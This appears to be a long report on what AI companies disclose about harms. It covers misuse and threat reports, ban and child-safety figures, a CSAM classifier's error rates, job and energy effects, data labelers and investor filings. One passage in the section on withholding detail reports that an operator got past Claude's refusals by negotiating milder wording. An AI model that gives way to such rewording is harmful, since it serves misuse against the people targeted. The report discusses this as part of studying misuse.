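Harm to victims is easier to find in the cyber cases. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa. The number is concrete, but it counts records, and some of the people in them may lose a great deal while others are unaffected. The surveillance cases have a similar problem. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) highlight a domestic system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. A human rights group would want to know the size of the system, but also whom the authorities questioned or arrested because of it.

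Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both have ties to the Partnership on AI, value these reports because they cover real cases, and note that Anthropic writes its reports to help governments, security teams and other AI developers stop similar threats. By that standard the reports are quite actionable, since a social media company can search for the fake accounts they describe and remove them. Ordinary people can use less of the information, although descriptions of fraud can help them. OpenAI's August report on a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, covered romance fraud, fake investments and people posing as the police, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

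Companies nearly always say they responded with a ban, which may not keep the user out. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects him to return and has built detection around his behavior. It could usefully disclose in a later report whether that detection worked.

### Bans, appeals and reports of child abuse

Enforcement figures cover everything a company acted on, so they don't have the selection problem of threat reports. Companies most often publish totals of banned accounts, appeals against bans, and reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse material. Only some of these totals can be turned into rates.

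| Figure | Rate a reader can calculate | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | Bans per million accounts, if the company also gives its total for the same period | How many offenders it missed, and how many people were behind the accounts |
| Appeals, and appeals that succeeded | Share of appeals that succeeded | Mistaken bans of people who didn't appeal |
| Reports to NCMEC | Reports per million users, if the company gives its number of users | How much material it missed, and how many children it showed |
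| Influence operations exposed | Operations exposed per month | How many were running |

Only the appeals figures yield a rate without other information, and that rate is easy to misread. In an invented example, a company bans a million accounts, 50,000 of the owners appeal, and 2,000 succeed. Four percent of appeals succeed, but only 0.2 percent of all bans are reversed. If the people who didn't appeal are all guilty, the company has made 2,000 mistakes, but if they are innocent as often as those who did, it has made about 40,000. People with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, so the real number would be somewhere between the two.

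OpenAI exposed 30 influence operations in two and a half years, or one a month. That rate reflects how quickly OpenAI investigates, and there could be far more operations than its staff have time to expose.

Anthropic published a rarer kind of count when it analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarized the activity on every account, so the analysis can show how common a method was among them, which a few hand-picked cases can't. But the wording doesn't make clear whether the 832 were all the accounts it banned for cyber misuse in that period. There may also be fewer people than accounts, since one person can run several. An operator with 29 accounts, like the man in Bangladesh, would make up 3.5 percent of a total that size.

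The number of reports a company makes to NCMEC is hard to interpret because it depends on how well the company detects abuse material as well as how much there is. OpenAI says that its child safety team reports all instances of abuse material, which can only mean all the instances it finds. It looks for known images by matching digital fingerprints, and for new ones with a classifier made by the nonprofit Thorn. If its reports doubled, readers would need to know how accurate these tools are to tell whether abuse had increased or detection had improved.

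### A model card that others can use

On November 16, OpenAI (2026) published that kind of information in a model card for its newest tool, an image classifier that estimates whether a picture is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The classifier is meant for images that nobody has catalogued yet, including AI-generated ones. ROOST, a launch partner that makes free safety software, reports in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that organizations can use the classifier for free if they have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

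The card covers both *recall*, another name for sensitivity, and *precision*, the share of flagged images that are abusive. Setting the classifier to flag more images usually raises recall and lowers precision.

The next table shows results from the card and from companies that tried the classifier early. Those companies' results and the comparison with OpenAI's existing tool come from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

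| Test | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images tagged as showing Black people | 61.3% caught | Recall |
| Abusive images tagged with other racial groups | 84.5% to 90.3% caught | Recall |
| Images uploaded by users, against OpenAI's existing tool | 48% fewer flags, with about as many abusive images found | Change in precision |
| Partner test by fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision |
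| Partner test by SafetyKit | 90% of cases involving drawings or animations caught | Recall |
| Partner test by invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Action taken |

OpenAI also estimated that an image flagged by the new tool was about twice as likely to contain abuse. This is the same finding as the 48 percent reduction in flags, because a tool that finds as many abusive images with 52 percent as many flags has 1.9 times the precision. A relative improvement alone doesn't show the tool's actual precision, but it helps with planning, since reviewers would look at about half as many disturbing pictures.

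The partners' percentages shouldn't be ranked against each other. There are many reasons a flagged case might not lead to a ban, so invideo AI's one in four doesn't mean the other three flagged cases were false alarms.

In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026), Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues welcome the card as the first of its kind. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell led the original proposal for model cards. They explain that platforms have depended on a handful of classifiers whose makers published almost nothing about how well they work. According to an earlier article in Tech Policy Press, buyers typically couldn't find out whether a product was trained on real abuse images or combined a nudity detector with an age estimator, two approaches that fail on different pictures. With error rates, a platform can decide where to set the threshold and when a person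 should check the result.

The racial gap is the most important finding Rodriguez and colleagues draw from the card. The classifier missed about 39 of every 100 abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 10 to 16 for the other groups. If the test images resemble those in circulation, Black children are less likely to get help. A platform that knows this can add other checks, and OpenAI now has a published figure to improve on.

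Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for disclosing the gap, but they expect it to investigate the cause and show progress. They also object that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which image classifiers respond to. The test images came from past NCMEC cases, and a classifier trained on another collection, such as the UK's, might perform quite differently. Nobody can say whether rival products are better or worse for Black children, because their makers don't publish cards.

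### Whether more detail would help offenders

Companies usually say they withhold detail about misuse because offenders would learn from it. Two cases give this some support. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic caught used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its tools, and to rebuild the ones that had been detected. When Claude refused requests from the operator of the Malaysian platform, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. People this persistent would study a company's detection rules if it published them.

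The argument doesn't apply to most of the missing information, though. Knowing how many influence operations a company found last year, or how many appeals it upheld, wouldn't help an offender evade a ban. Anthropic already publishes much more revealing material, including the domains and aliases its targets used and the timing that exposed the 70 fake news sites.

It is also a poor explanation for why OpenAI's October report named none of the roughly dozen outlets where the Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles. NPR identified two of them, Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, the day the report came out. The operators already knew where their articles had appeared, so OpenAI was withholding the names only from readers and other editors. OpenAI may instead have wanted to spare small publications the embarrassment.

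Publishing miss rates is harder to justify, because a fraudster who learned that a company catches only one scam in ten might be encouraged. Yet OpenAI has published miss rates for child abuse images, a highly sensitive subject, and limits who can use the classifier instead of hiding how often it fails. Rodriguez and colleagues think fear of criticism or legal liability is a major obstacle to such openness. That fear seems a likelier reason for the missing totals than the risk of helping fraudsters, who would have no use for a count of victims that could be very useful to a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer.

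## What do companies disclose about effects on jobs, energy and the people who label data?

AI affects many people who never use it. An employer may automate work that would have gone to a new graduate, and a data center may draw on a town's water. Companies publish a great deal about how people use AI at work, but only a few figures on energy and water, and very little about the people who label training data and moderate content.

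### How usage reports are built

The newest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, published in June, uses a small sample of conversations taken every day, while earlier editions each covered a single week (Anthropic, 2026). As in Anthropic's studies of distress, an AI model classifies the conversations. It sorts them by purpose (work, personal or coursework), by what Claude produced, and by the most similar task in O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation.

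The model also classifies conversations as automation or augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task and gives little further input, or just asks for changes to the result. In augmentation, the user works on the task with Claude, or asks Claude to check or explain something.

OpenAI's equivalent, Signals, draws on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). The October release, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Software sorts the messages. OpenAI gives figures for smaller regions, such as US states, only where its privacy thresholds allow. This dataset leaves out employer-managed accounts, which OpenAI covers separately.

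Microsoft (2026) counts people instead of tasks, estimating the share of working-age people who used any generative AI product in a given period. It bases the estimate on anonymized data from its own software and adjusts for countries where other companies' systems are more common. Coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

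It's hard to tell from a conversation what the user does for a living. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* draws on better information than usual, because customers of the company's business product can give their department and role when they sign up. Only 21.8 percent of their work messages concerned tasks typical of their own occupation, while 16.8 percent concerned tasks typical of someone else's and 61.5 percent were generic, such as writing emails. A rise in bookkeeping requests might therefore come from bookkeepers or from shop owners who no longer pay a bookkeeper.

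### How much use is automated, and where

Anthropic classed 45 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as automation and 52 percent as augmentation. Businesses that build Claude into their own software use it for automation more often. In September 2025, Anthropic found automation in 77 percent of their traffic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025). Anthropic reported that by February 2026 the automated share of this traffic had fallen sharply from three months earlier.

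These figures are easy to misread. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) described 77 percent of use as three-quarters of companies, although a few heavy customers could account for much of that use. The term "automation" also suggests more job loss than its definition supports. Asking Claude to translate a letter counts as automation, even if the user would never have paid a translator.

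The automated share could also rise if people moved from Claude's chat products to Claude Code, even if they brought the same work. When people use the chat products to write a blog post, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. Claude Code works more independently, and its median session has a single human prompt.

Microsoft publishes the broadest figures on uneven AI adoption. It estimates that the share of working-age people worldwide who use AI rose from 16.3 percent in the second half of 2025 to 17.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, as IT-Online reported. Microsoft put the rate at 27.5 percent in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South, with 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 percent in the US. Microsoft says the gap between North and South is widening. The gap grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points, but the North's rate was about 1.8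 times the South's in both periods.

Anthropic found a similar split between countries. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 percent of use adjusted for population, up from 45 percent. Use became more even within the US, where the top five states' share fell from 30 to 24 percent between August 2025 and February 2026. Both companies are describing who may miss out on AI's benefits. But AI can also harm people in countries with few users. For example, a worker there can lose a contract when a foreign client automates.

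### Why exposure isn't job loss

Usage reports show which jobs are *exposed*, meaning that AI could do or already does some of their tasks. In 49 percent of occupations, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, but this doesn't mean that half of all jobs are at risk.

A firm with ten bookkeepers might adopt AI software that halves the time each client takes. It would still need all ten if lower prices doubled the number of clients, but only five if the number stayed the same. The share of bookkeeping tasks done with AI would be the same in both cases.

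OpenAI makes much the same argument in *The AI jobs transition framework* (April 2026), where it calls exposure alone "too blunt a measure" to predict disruption. It therefore also considers whether a person is still central to the work and whether demand would grow enough if the price fell. OpenAI applied these questions to 921 occupations covering about 148 million US jobs, and put about 18 percent of the jobs at relatively higher short-term risk of automation.

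That is nearly 27 million jobs, but "relatively higher" could mean that one in ten of them will disappear, or nine in ten. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* states that its categories are not forecasts. Workers in the highest-risk group already use AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as less exposed workers do, according to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), though still for only a fraction of the tasks it could do.

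To measure job loss from AI, a researcher needs to know which employers adopted it and when, and how many people they hired, dismissed and paid before and after. The researcher also needs to know what happened at similar employers that didn't adopt AI, and why managers cut staff, because a company with falling sales may attribute its layoffs to AI.

### Studies that link AI to employment

Anthropic has looked beyond usage data in several studies this year. In March, its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined data on Claude usage with the US government's monthly household survey. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI, giving automated work full weight and augmented work half. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero.

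After ChatGPT's release, unemployment followed much the same path among the most exposed quarter of workers as among those with no exposure. However, people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022. That result was only just statistically significant, and some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

Anthropic discloses that its method could miss an extra rise in unemployment smaller than around one percentage point. If the most exposed quarter of workers is about 37 million people, based on OpenAI's total for US jobs, several hundred thousand of them could lose their jobs without the study detecting it. The study also matched AI use to occupations, not employers, so it can't show whether the firms that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI.

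Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on November 23, reports what employers said in 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI and ten were hiring more, but only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an AI agent began checking documents. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that contractors, especially offshore ones, were affected first. Their losses wouldn't show up in US layoff figures.

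Anthropic chose the companies from among its own customers, aiming for variety, so the two-thirds figure isn't an estimate for the whole economy. But the study is unusually actionable, because it gives a labor ministry that tracks only layoffs a good reason to track vacancies too.

Anthropic has also studied its own workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which found that junior technical positions made up a shrinking share of hiring, and that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The junior share fell from nearly 30 percent to 9 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). A smaller share needn't mean fewer people, since 9 percent of 400 hires is more than 30 percent of 100. The claim that agents can do junior employees' work is also good advertising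 for agents, and researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the company's motives, with a share sale expected within weeks.

Anthropic's June survey linked about 9,700 users' answers to their use of Claude. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and 38 percent of that group (about 4 percent of all respondents) blamed AI. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60 percent. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own prospects. However, the survey left out anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, so it would tend to miss people who had lost a job and stopped using Claude.

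Two studies from outside the AI companies used the kind of employer data that usage reports lack, and reached opposite results. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, matched a Danish survey of firms' technology to records of every wage payment. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11 percent further below its earlier trend than employment at other firms. The entire gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but didn't lay off more people. Wages didn't change, and the effect was too small to show in national employment.

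*We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that headcount at US firms grew by about 10 percent in the two years after they adopted AI. The study links workforce records for more than 21,000 firms to spending data from Ramp, the company that published it. Only the firms that invested heavily in AI grew, and adopters were already larger, faster-growing and more likely to have venture capital. The Danish comparison deals with those differences more convincingly, though its firms adopted AI in 2023, long before today's agents.

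The Danish and US researchers knew which firms had AI but not what employees did with it. AI companies have that information and could let outsiders match it to payroll records under privacy protections. Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that analyses published by AI labs "often answer the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers.

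A company's choice of what to measure can hide a harm. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million Americans used ChatGPT in March to plan, start, run or grow a business. Many owners could never have afforded to hire this help, but when an owner would otherwise have hired an assistant, someone loses a job. A count of users can't separate the two cases.

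### Leaders' predictions and company scenarios

The companies' leaders have often made bolder predictions than their economists. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Two months later, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that customer support jobs would be "totally, totally gone". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has since warned that the company's shift toward experienced hires will spread and hit the wider economy hard, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

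In September, Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the US economy. The figures below come from *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026).

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks using AI | GDP, compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% larger | Little effect |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% larger | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% larger | Nearly 12% |

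Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range, and it reaches only the lower end. The economists left out recessions, robotics and the chance that laid-off workers spend less, which leads to more layoffs. Unemployment could therefore be higher than the model's estimate for the same amount of automation. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and workers as a whole earn about what they would have earned without AI, even though the country is much richer.

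Readers can enter their own assumptions into the model in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which makes it more useful than a remark in an interview. A finance ministry, for example, could use the model to test its budget.

The economists and the chief executive disagree more at OpenAI. The company's researchers think even the higher-risk jobs are more likely to be reorganized or grow than to disappear, according to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*.

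### What the companies want governments to do

Both companies have published ideas for dealing with these effects. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (October 2025) groups proposals by how severely AI disrupts work, and presents them more as ideas for debate than as a policy platform. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) has a wider range of proposals. The table lists some of the main proposals.

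| Proposal | Harm | Trigger | Who would pay | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help for displaced workers, modeled on aid for those who lose jobs to trade | Job loss | Moderate disruption | Taxpayers | Government |
| Anthropic: a tax on AI use | Public revenue lost as work moves away from people | Moderate disruption | AI companies and their customers | Legislators |
| Anthropic: a national fund with stakes in AI | Gains going to a few owners | Rapid disruption | The state, as investor | Government |
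| OpenAI: a safety net that expands automatically | Job loss | Economic indicators passing preset levels | Taxpayers | Government |
| OpenAI: a public wealth fund | Gains going to a few owners | None | To be settled with AI companies | Government and AI companies |
| OpenAI: trials of a 32-hour week at full pay | Workers missing out on productivity gains | None | Employers | Employers and unions |

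The proposals identify harms reasonably well, and they are clearer about who would pay than about how much. Governments would do most of the work. The proposed tax on AI use stands out because Anthropic would have to pay it or pass it on to customers.

The automatic safety net OpenAI proposes has the best kind of trigger, since officials would agree on it before a crisis, but it still needs a specific indicator and threshold. A trigger based on unemployment might never respond to the harm that employers described to Anthropic, because companies can stop advertising junior jobs without laying anyone off. Aid for displaced workers would also miss graduates who never got a first job.

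### Energy and water

Reuel and colleagues gave developers' environmental reporting scores near zero, and Google's August 2025 estimate is one of the few detailed exceptions. In *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth and colleagues estimate that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of that, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle backup machines 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. Counting only the active AI chips, as some earlier estimates did, would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

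The estimate leaves out model training, networks outside Google's data centers and the user's device. It doesn't cover images or video. A month earlier, the French company Mistral, working with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency, published a broader study of its model Mistral Large 2.

| | Google: median Gemini text prompt | Mistral: answer of 400 tokens, about a page |
|---|---|---|
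| Greenhouse gases (CO2 equivalent) | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 ml | 45 ml |
| Training | Left out | In a separate total |

Mistral's figure for emissions per answer is 38 times Google's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the answers may differ in length and the companies counted different things. Mistral also reported that training its model and running it for 18 months produced 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and used 281,000 cubic meters of water. Readers can't work out a similar total from Google's estimate.

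Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use at the University of California, Riverside, objected that Google counted the water that cools its data centers but not the water used by the power plants that supply them. Ren and the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao also objected that Google lowered its carbon figure to account for clean energy it buys elsewhere. At roughly the US average of 370 grams per kilowatt-hour, generating 0.24 watt-hours would emit about 0.09 grams of carbon dioxide, three times the figure Google published.

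Elsworth and colleagues justify their measurement boundary by saying it covers what Google directly controls, and they leave training to future work. That boundary is reasonable for engineers trying to make prompts more efficient, and Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt in a year. It is less useful to a town deciding whether to approve a data center, because the town needs local totals. Google's data centers used 27 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, so better efficiency had not stopped total use from growing.

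A median also can't be multiplied by the number of prompts to get total energy use. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long task uses 24, the median is still 0.24, but the average is 2.6. Long tasks have become much more common since Google made its estimate. Altman's June 2025 figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an "average" ChatGPT query is even harder to use, because he gave it in a blog post without explaining how it was calculated.

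Some companies have begun to address a more local harm, the rise in electricity prices caused by data centers. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover the price increases that its data centers cause for consumers. The promise is specific about who is at risk and what the company will do, but households would need figures for their own area to know whether Anthropic had kept it.

### People who label data and moderate content

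AI companies rely on people to rate answers, write examples and label disturbing material, often through contractors. System cards rarely give basic facts about these workers, such as their pay, location and wellbeing. In its 2025 card for Claude 4, Anthropic said it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working practices, but it gave no wage, country or number of workers. Google DeepMind was a little more specific in its first Gemini report (2023), where it set a local living wage as the minimum for this work.

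Older research papers contain more detail about data workers. OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors and includes a small survey of their nationalities and job satisfaction. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) gives pay rates for workers who tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers also warned these workers about the content and asked how the work had affected them. Companies can therefore collect and publish this information without much difficulty, at least for a single project.

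The best-known account of harm to data labelers came from a journalist. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. They worked for a contractor, Sama, whose contracts with OpenAI set a rate of $12.50 an hour. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health support. A company that buys labeling through a contractor may not know what the workers earn, but it could require the contractor to report their pay, then publish the figures itself.

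## What do filings to investors say about AI harm?

In the US, a rule called Item 105 requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its material risks under the heading "Risk Factors", both in the S-1 it files before its first share sale and in its annual report, Form 10-K. The company also reports some important events on Form 8-K as they happen. False statements and misleading half-truths can lead to lawsuits or penalties. British law similarly requires annual reports to describe a company's principal risks.

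*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) explains that a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. For an event that may never happen, both its likelihood and its size matter. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people dangerous medical advice, and its maker has a 10 percent chance of a $50 million fine. Investors would care about the expected cost of $5 million if the company had $20 million in annual revenue, but would hardly notice it if the company had $200 billion, even though the same number of people got the bad advice. If these people can't sue and no regulator can impose a fine, the harm may never become material to either company.

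Filings to investors focus on harm to the company, and cover harm to other people mainly when it could cost the company money. Some European rules also require companies to report their effects on others, an approach called double materiality.

### More warnings, few details

Warnings about AI have become common in US companies' annual reports to investors. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 US companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. A single mention was enough to count, and the average company had 2.7 sentences on AI risk in 2024.

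The researchers then read the AI passages from 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms. Those ten averaged 17 sentences on legal risks, 11 on competition and 8 on what the researchers called societal risks. The last figure probably overstates how much they wrote about harm to others, because the category includes cyberattacks on the company itself. None of the 50 companies mentioned AI's environmental harm or people losing their jobs to it. The large technology firms tended to blame societal risks on third parties. Meta, for example, warned that it might not know or be able to control what others do with AI technologies.

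In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used an AI model to classify passages about AI risk by their level of detail. The passages came from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 UK-listed companies, published from 2020 to early 2026. In 2025, 41.2 percent of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3 percent described how the harm could happen and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Most of the others that mentioned AI risk only named an area of risk, such as regulation. Only about 11 percent of the reports that mentioned AI risk did so purely in boilerplate.

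The 4.3 percent figure somewhat understates how many reports contain detailed warnings. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the grade that most of its passages received, so a report with one detailed warning and three vague ones didn't count as substantive. About a tenth of the reports that mention AI risk have been substantive since 2023, even though the total number of these reports has grown enormously.

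The reports almost never described actual harm. The AI model found descriptions of past incidents in just seven of the 9,821 reports, and when the researchers read those passages, they confirmed only four. The model may have missed some, since the sample the researchers used to check its accuracy contained no real case of harm.

### Counting names, dates and figures

Jaworski and Sutton's grades depend on an AI model's judgment. Accounting researchers have a cruder measure that is easier to repeat. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu used software to count names of people, places and organizations, dates, and figures such as percentages and sums of money:

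specificity = number of specific items ÷ total number of words

Research has found that investors reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and that analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks. This suggests the specific text gave readers information they could use.

A statement from Anthropic's S-1 shows how the count works. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warns that bad actors "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks", using AI to discover vulnerabilities, generate malware and evade detection tools. That part of the sentence has 21 words and no name, date or figure, so it scores zero. Anthropic's own threat report from September would have supplied the missing details:

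> *This sentence is invented, based on a case in the threat report:* "A group from Russia took more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa."

This sentence has two places and a figure in 17 words, or about 18 specific items per 100 words.

But a company can score well without writing anything about itself. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an asset manager, which noted that the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and that the law might bring compliance burdens, higher costs and penalties. That passage scores about 10 per 100 words, though almost any company doing business in Europe could have written the same thing.

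### Do real incidents reach the filings?

Risk factors mostly describe what might happen. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether companies also report incidents that have already happened. They took 307 incidents involving 21 US-listed companies from the AI Incident Database, then searched the relevant company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

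| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same technology and the same harm | 84 | 27.4% |
| A general warning about one of the two | 194 | 63.2% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

To check their searches, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the unreported incidents and found no further disclosures. Because this was only a sample, the searches could still have missed disclosures for up to 7 percent of the unreported incidents, or about 20, which wouldn't change the overall finding much.

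Companies seem to disclose incidents in filings when the incidents cost them money or lead to lawsuits. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for its self-driving car business, Cruise. None of the 127 incidents involving misinformation, harmful content or errors by generative AI led to a specific disclosure, although these most resemble the harms that chatbot companies test for.

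Many of the unreported incidents were minor. Chincholikar and Chawla rated 215 of the 307 as limited in severity. They also stress that a missing disclosure doesn't mean a company broke the law. Still, companies reported the incident or its legal consequences in only two of the 42 severe cases.

Allmendinger and colleagues applied an easier test by checking whether companies had disclosed the *type* of risk involved in an incident. They matched 1,901 incidents to filings from before and after each one, using AI models to sort both into 24 types. For half the incidents, the company never disclosed the type. Companies disclosed it for 67 percent of system failures, such as false output and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of incidents involving disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information people rely on, or concentrated power.

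### Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

The two incident studies together give a rough picture of the three large listed companies that build frontier models.

| | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures whose type the company had already disclosed | 66% | 61% | 60% |
| Disinformation and similar harms to society whose type it had already disclosed | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Incidents checked by Chincholikar and Chawla | 86 | 81 | 35 |
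| Of those, incidents or legal consequences it reported | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference between the first two rows. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet warned of the first type of harm, but not the second, in its annual reports from before and after the incidents. They argue this is because identifiable victims can complain, sue or leave, whereas harm to the public at large rarely gives anyone a claim. Counting a general warning about product failures as a match for the Gemini incident is generous, though, because it would lead few readers to expect a chatbot to tell someone to die.

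Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a whole chapter on manipulation, one of these neglected subjects. But Alphabet's filings, like its Gemini 3 model cards, contain little useful information about dependence and unsafe use. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet and Meta disclosed little about these risks from their chatbots.

Unusually, Meta's filings cover some harms better than its model cards do. Meta and Microsoft account for much of the disclosure about discrimination and privacy in the filings, yet Meta's newer model cards have little on bias tests. In its January 2026 annual report, Meta also warns of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". This warning is fairly concrete, but Allmendinger and colleagues object that Meta added AI agents to its warnings without acknowledging that the risk had already materialized.

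Microsoft has measured a gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries. A test based on investors' interests tends to leave out this kind of effect, because people in the countries that fall behind have no obvious claim against the company.

Filings have improved on some subjects. The share of incidents that were of a type companies never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that affected groups or society, the share fell from 85 percent before 2024 to 3 percent since. For disinformation and the other harms to society, it fell only from 99 to 96 percent.

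### The prospectuses of Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic's S-1 has far more on risk than most. Its risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns xAI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's original filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

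Readers disagree about how frank those warnings are. Mills calls them the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger quite a lot and tries to sound like a normal company. Both views have some basis. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but it also presents the damage as a business problem. For example, it says the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

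Coverage of everyday harm is uneven. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of human skills. Anthropic could have made the mention of overreliance much more informative by citing the rates from its own study of disempowerment in Claude conversations.

A filing to investors can sometimes be more specific than a system card. In its prospectus, SpaceX warns that two features it chose to offer, Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, carry heightened risks, including sexual images of people who haven't consented and abusive or discriminatory content. A user worried about fake sexual images would have learned more from the prospectus than from xAI's narrower 2025 model cards.

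Both incident studies left out OpenAI because they covered only publicly traded companies. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any publicly traded company except Alphabet.

### Why the warnings are long and general

If a company leaves out a material risk, shareholders who lose money when the harm occurs may sue, while adding another general warning has almost no downside. The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 also encourages caution by shielding some forecasts from lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings. This protection does not cover initial public offerings.

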